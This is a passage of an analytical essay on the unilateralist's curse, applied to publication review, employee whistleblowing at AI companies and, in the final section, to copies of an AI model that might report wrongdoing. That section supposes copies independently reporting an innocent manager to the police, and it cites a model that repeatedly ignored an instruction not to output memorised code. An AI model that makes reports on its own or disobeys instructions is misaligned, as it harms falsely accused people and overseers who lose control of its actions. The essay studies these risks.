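| The team alone | 94% | Practically never |
| The team and its own reviewer | 48% | 0.03% |
| The team and one reviewer shared by all ten | 24% | 25% |

With separate reviewers, a harmful finding is published if any one of the ten teams and its reviewer are both mistaken. A shared reviewer makes one decision that binds every team, much as Gregory Breit's committee did for American papers on fission in 1940. Sharing a reviewer halves the chance of a harmful publication, but it also keeps a quarter of the good findings from being published. If good and harmful findings are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad, the two arrangements do about equally well, so a shared reviewer makes sense mainly for findings that could do great harm.

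The reviewer must also have nothing to gain from a refusal. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to delay publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. The company claimed the paper didn't yet meet its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected it of suppressing criticism, and Gebru left. Shevlane thinks the same kind of internal review probably helped companies withhold risky models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal protects the public or the company, so a body outside the company would usually provide better evidence, as long as it understands the work and can keep it confidential.

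### Employees who disclose

People inside an AI company can disclose things that nobody else knows, such as a failed safety test that managers ignored. An employee considering disclosure may notice that none of her colleagues has spoken up. But they chose to work there, the company pays them, and many have signed confidentiality agreements.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too weak because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. If they were right, an employee could be convinced that the public should know something and still have good reason to stay silent.

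Suppose an employee is deciding whether to disclose a test result that twenty of her colleagues have also seen. Each colleague would judge correctly 75% of the time whether to disclose it, but because of the risk to their jobs, those in favour would act only 1% of the time. The silence of all twenty therefore lowers the odds that disclosure is right by only about 10%. If she asked them in confidence and all twenty advised against it, the odds would fall by a factor of about 27, even with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. She should therefore ask a few of them, though asking may expose her.

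A confidential reporting channel reduces this problem. The 2024 letter called on companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Its signers accepted that employees should try such a process, where one existed, before going public. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which protected some employees of the most advanced AI developers when they reported a catastrophic danger. It covered people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They could report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. An engineer on another team who saw the same test result would have had to rely on other laws, as would anyone who went to a newspaper.

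Reporting to an official also makes an honest mistake less harmful. If each of twenty employees has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the public needs to know something, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 64%. If they all report to the same official, who has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing with them, the chance of a wrongful disclosure is about 6%. The mistaken reports that the official rejects waste some of the official's time. Reporting to an official helps only if the official is competent and free to act, and an employee who has seen regulators ignore earlier complaints has a stronger case for going to the press.

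Employers can reply that an insider often knows only some of the relevant facts. As an outsider, Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding GPT-2 out of greed, but one conversation convinced him that its staff had debated the decision much more than their announcement suggested. An engineer who sees one failed test may be just as mistaken about another team, which might have repeated the test or might already be fixing the fault. So she should normally ask before she acts. If managers refuse to answer or punish her for asking, that is some evidence that her worry is justified.

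A leak also harms the employer in a way that the leaker may overlook. Managers tend to respond by letting fewer people see sensitive results, which makes another leak less likely but leaves fewer people in a position to notice a mistake. Colleagues who never leaked anything lose access too, so the leaker has in effect acted for all of them. But managers who are certain that nobody will ever go outside the company have less reason to take internal complaints seriously, so a small chance of disclosure can protect colleagues who prefer to complain internally.

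The employee can usually report that managers ignored a dangerous result without explaining how to reproduce it. Publishing the technical details as well is a second decision, and the case for exposing the managers doesn't justify it. All her colleagues with access and every team able to rediscover the finding could also have published those details.

Some employees resign and warn the public in general terms, as a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026 did. Such a warning needn't reveal secrets, so many more people could give one, and it doesn't override colleagues who would rather keep a particular document private. But the public can't check a general warning the way it can check a document, and the company loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

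### Copies of one AI system

AI systems that work with a company's files could also come across wrongdoing, and a developer could allow them to report it. If the company runs a thousand copies of the same model and they all conclude that a manager has committed fraud, their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of a thousand independent witnesses. With a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the thousand copies count as about 1.1 independent judgements.

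Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 illustrate how such a correlation can arise. The company asked the model to find security flaws that testers had added to publicly available code. According to Help Net Security, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Ten runs that find a flaw by comparing a program with the same remembered original are not fully independent, and if that original is out of date, all ten can make the same mistake.

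Although the copies count as roughly one peer when their judgments are used as evidence, they may count as separate agents when the curse is applied to their actions. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's answers, so two copies that read the same file can respond differently. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of reporting an innocent manager to the police. If a thousand copies read the file and decide separately, at least one false report is almost certain.

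A developer could require most of the copies to agree before any of them reports. This would nearly eliminate false reports that come from chance, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that all the copies share. The developer could also forbid reports without a person's approval, but a model may not reliably obey. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, and it repeatedly did anyway. It would be safer to give the copies no way to contact the police, and to send their concerns to a person who can look at the original documents. A second model could help check them, but only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.
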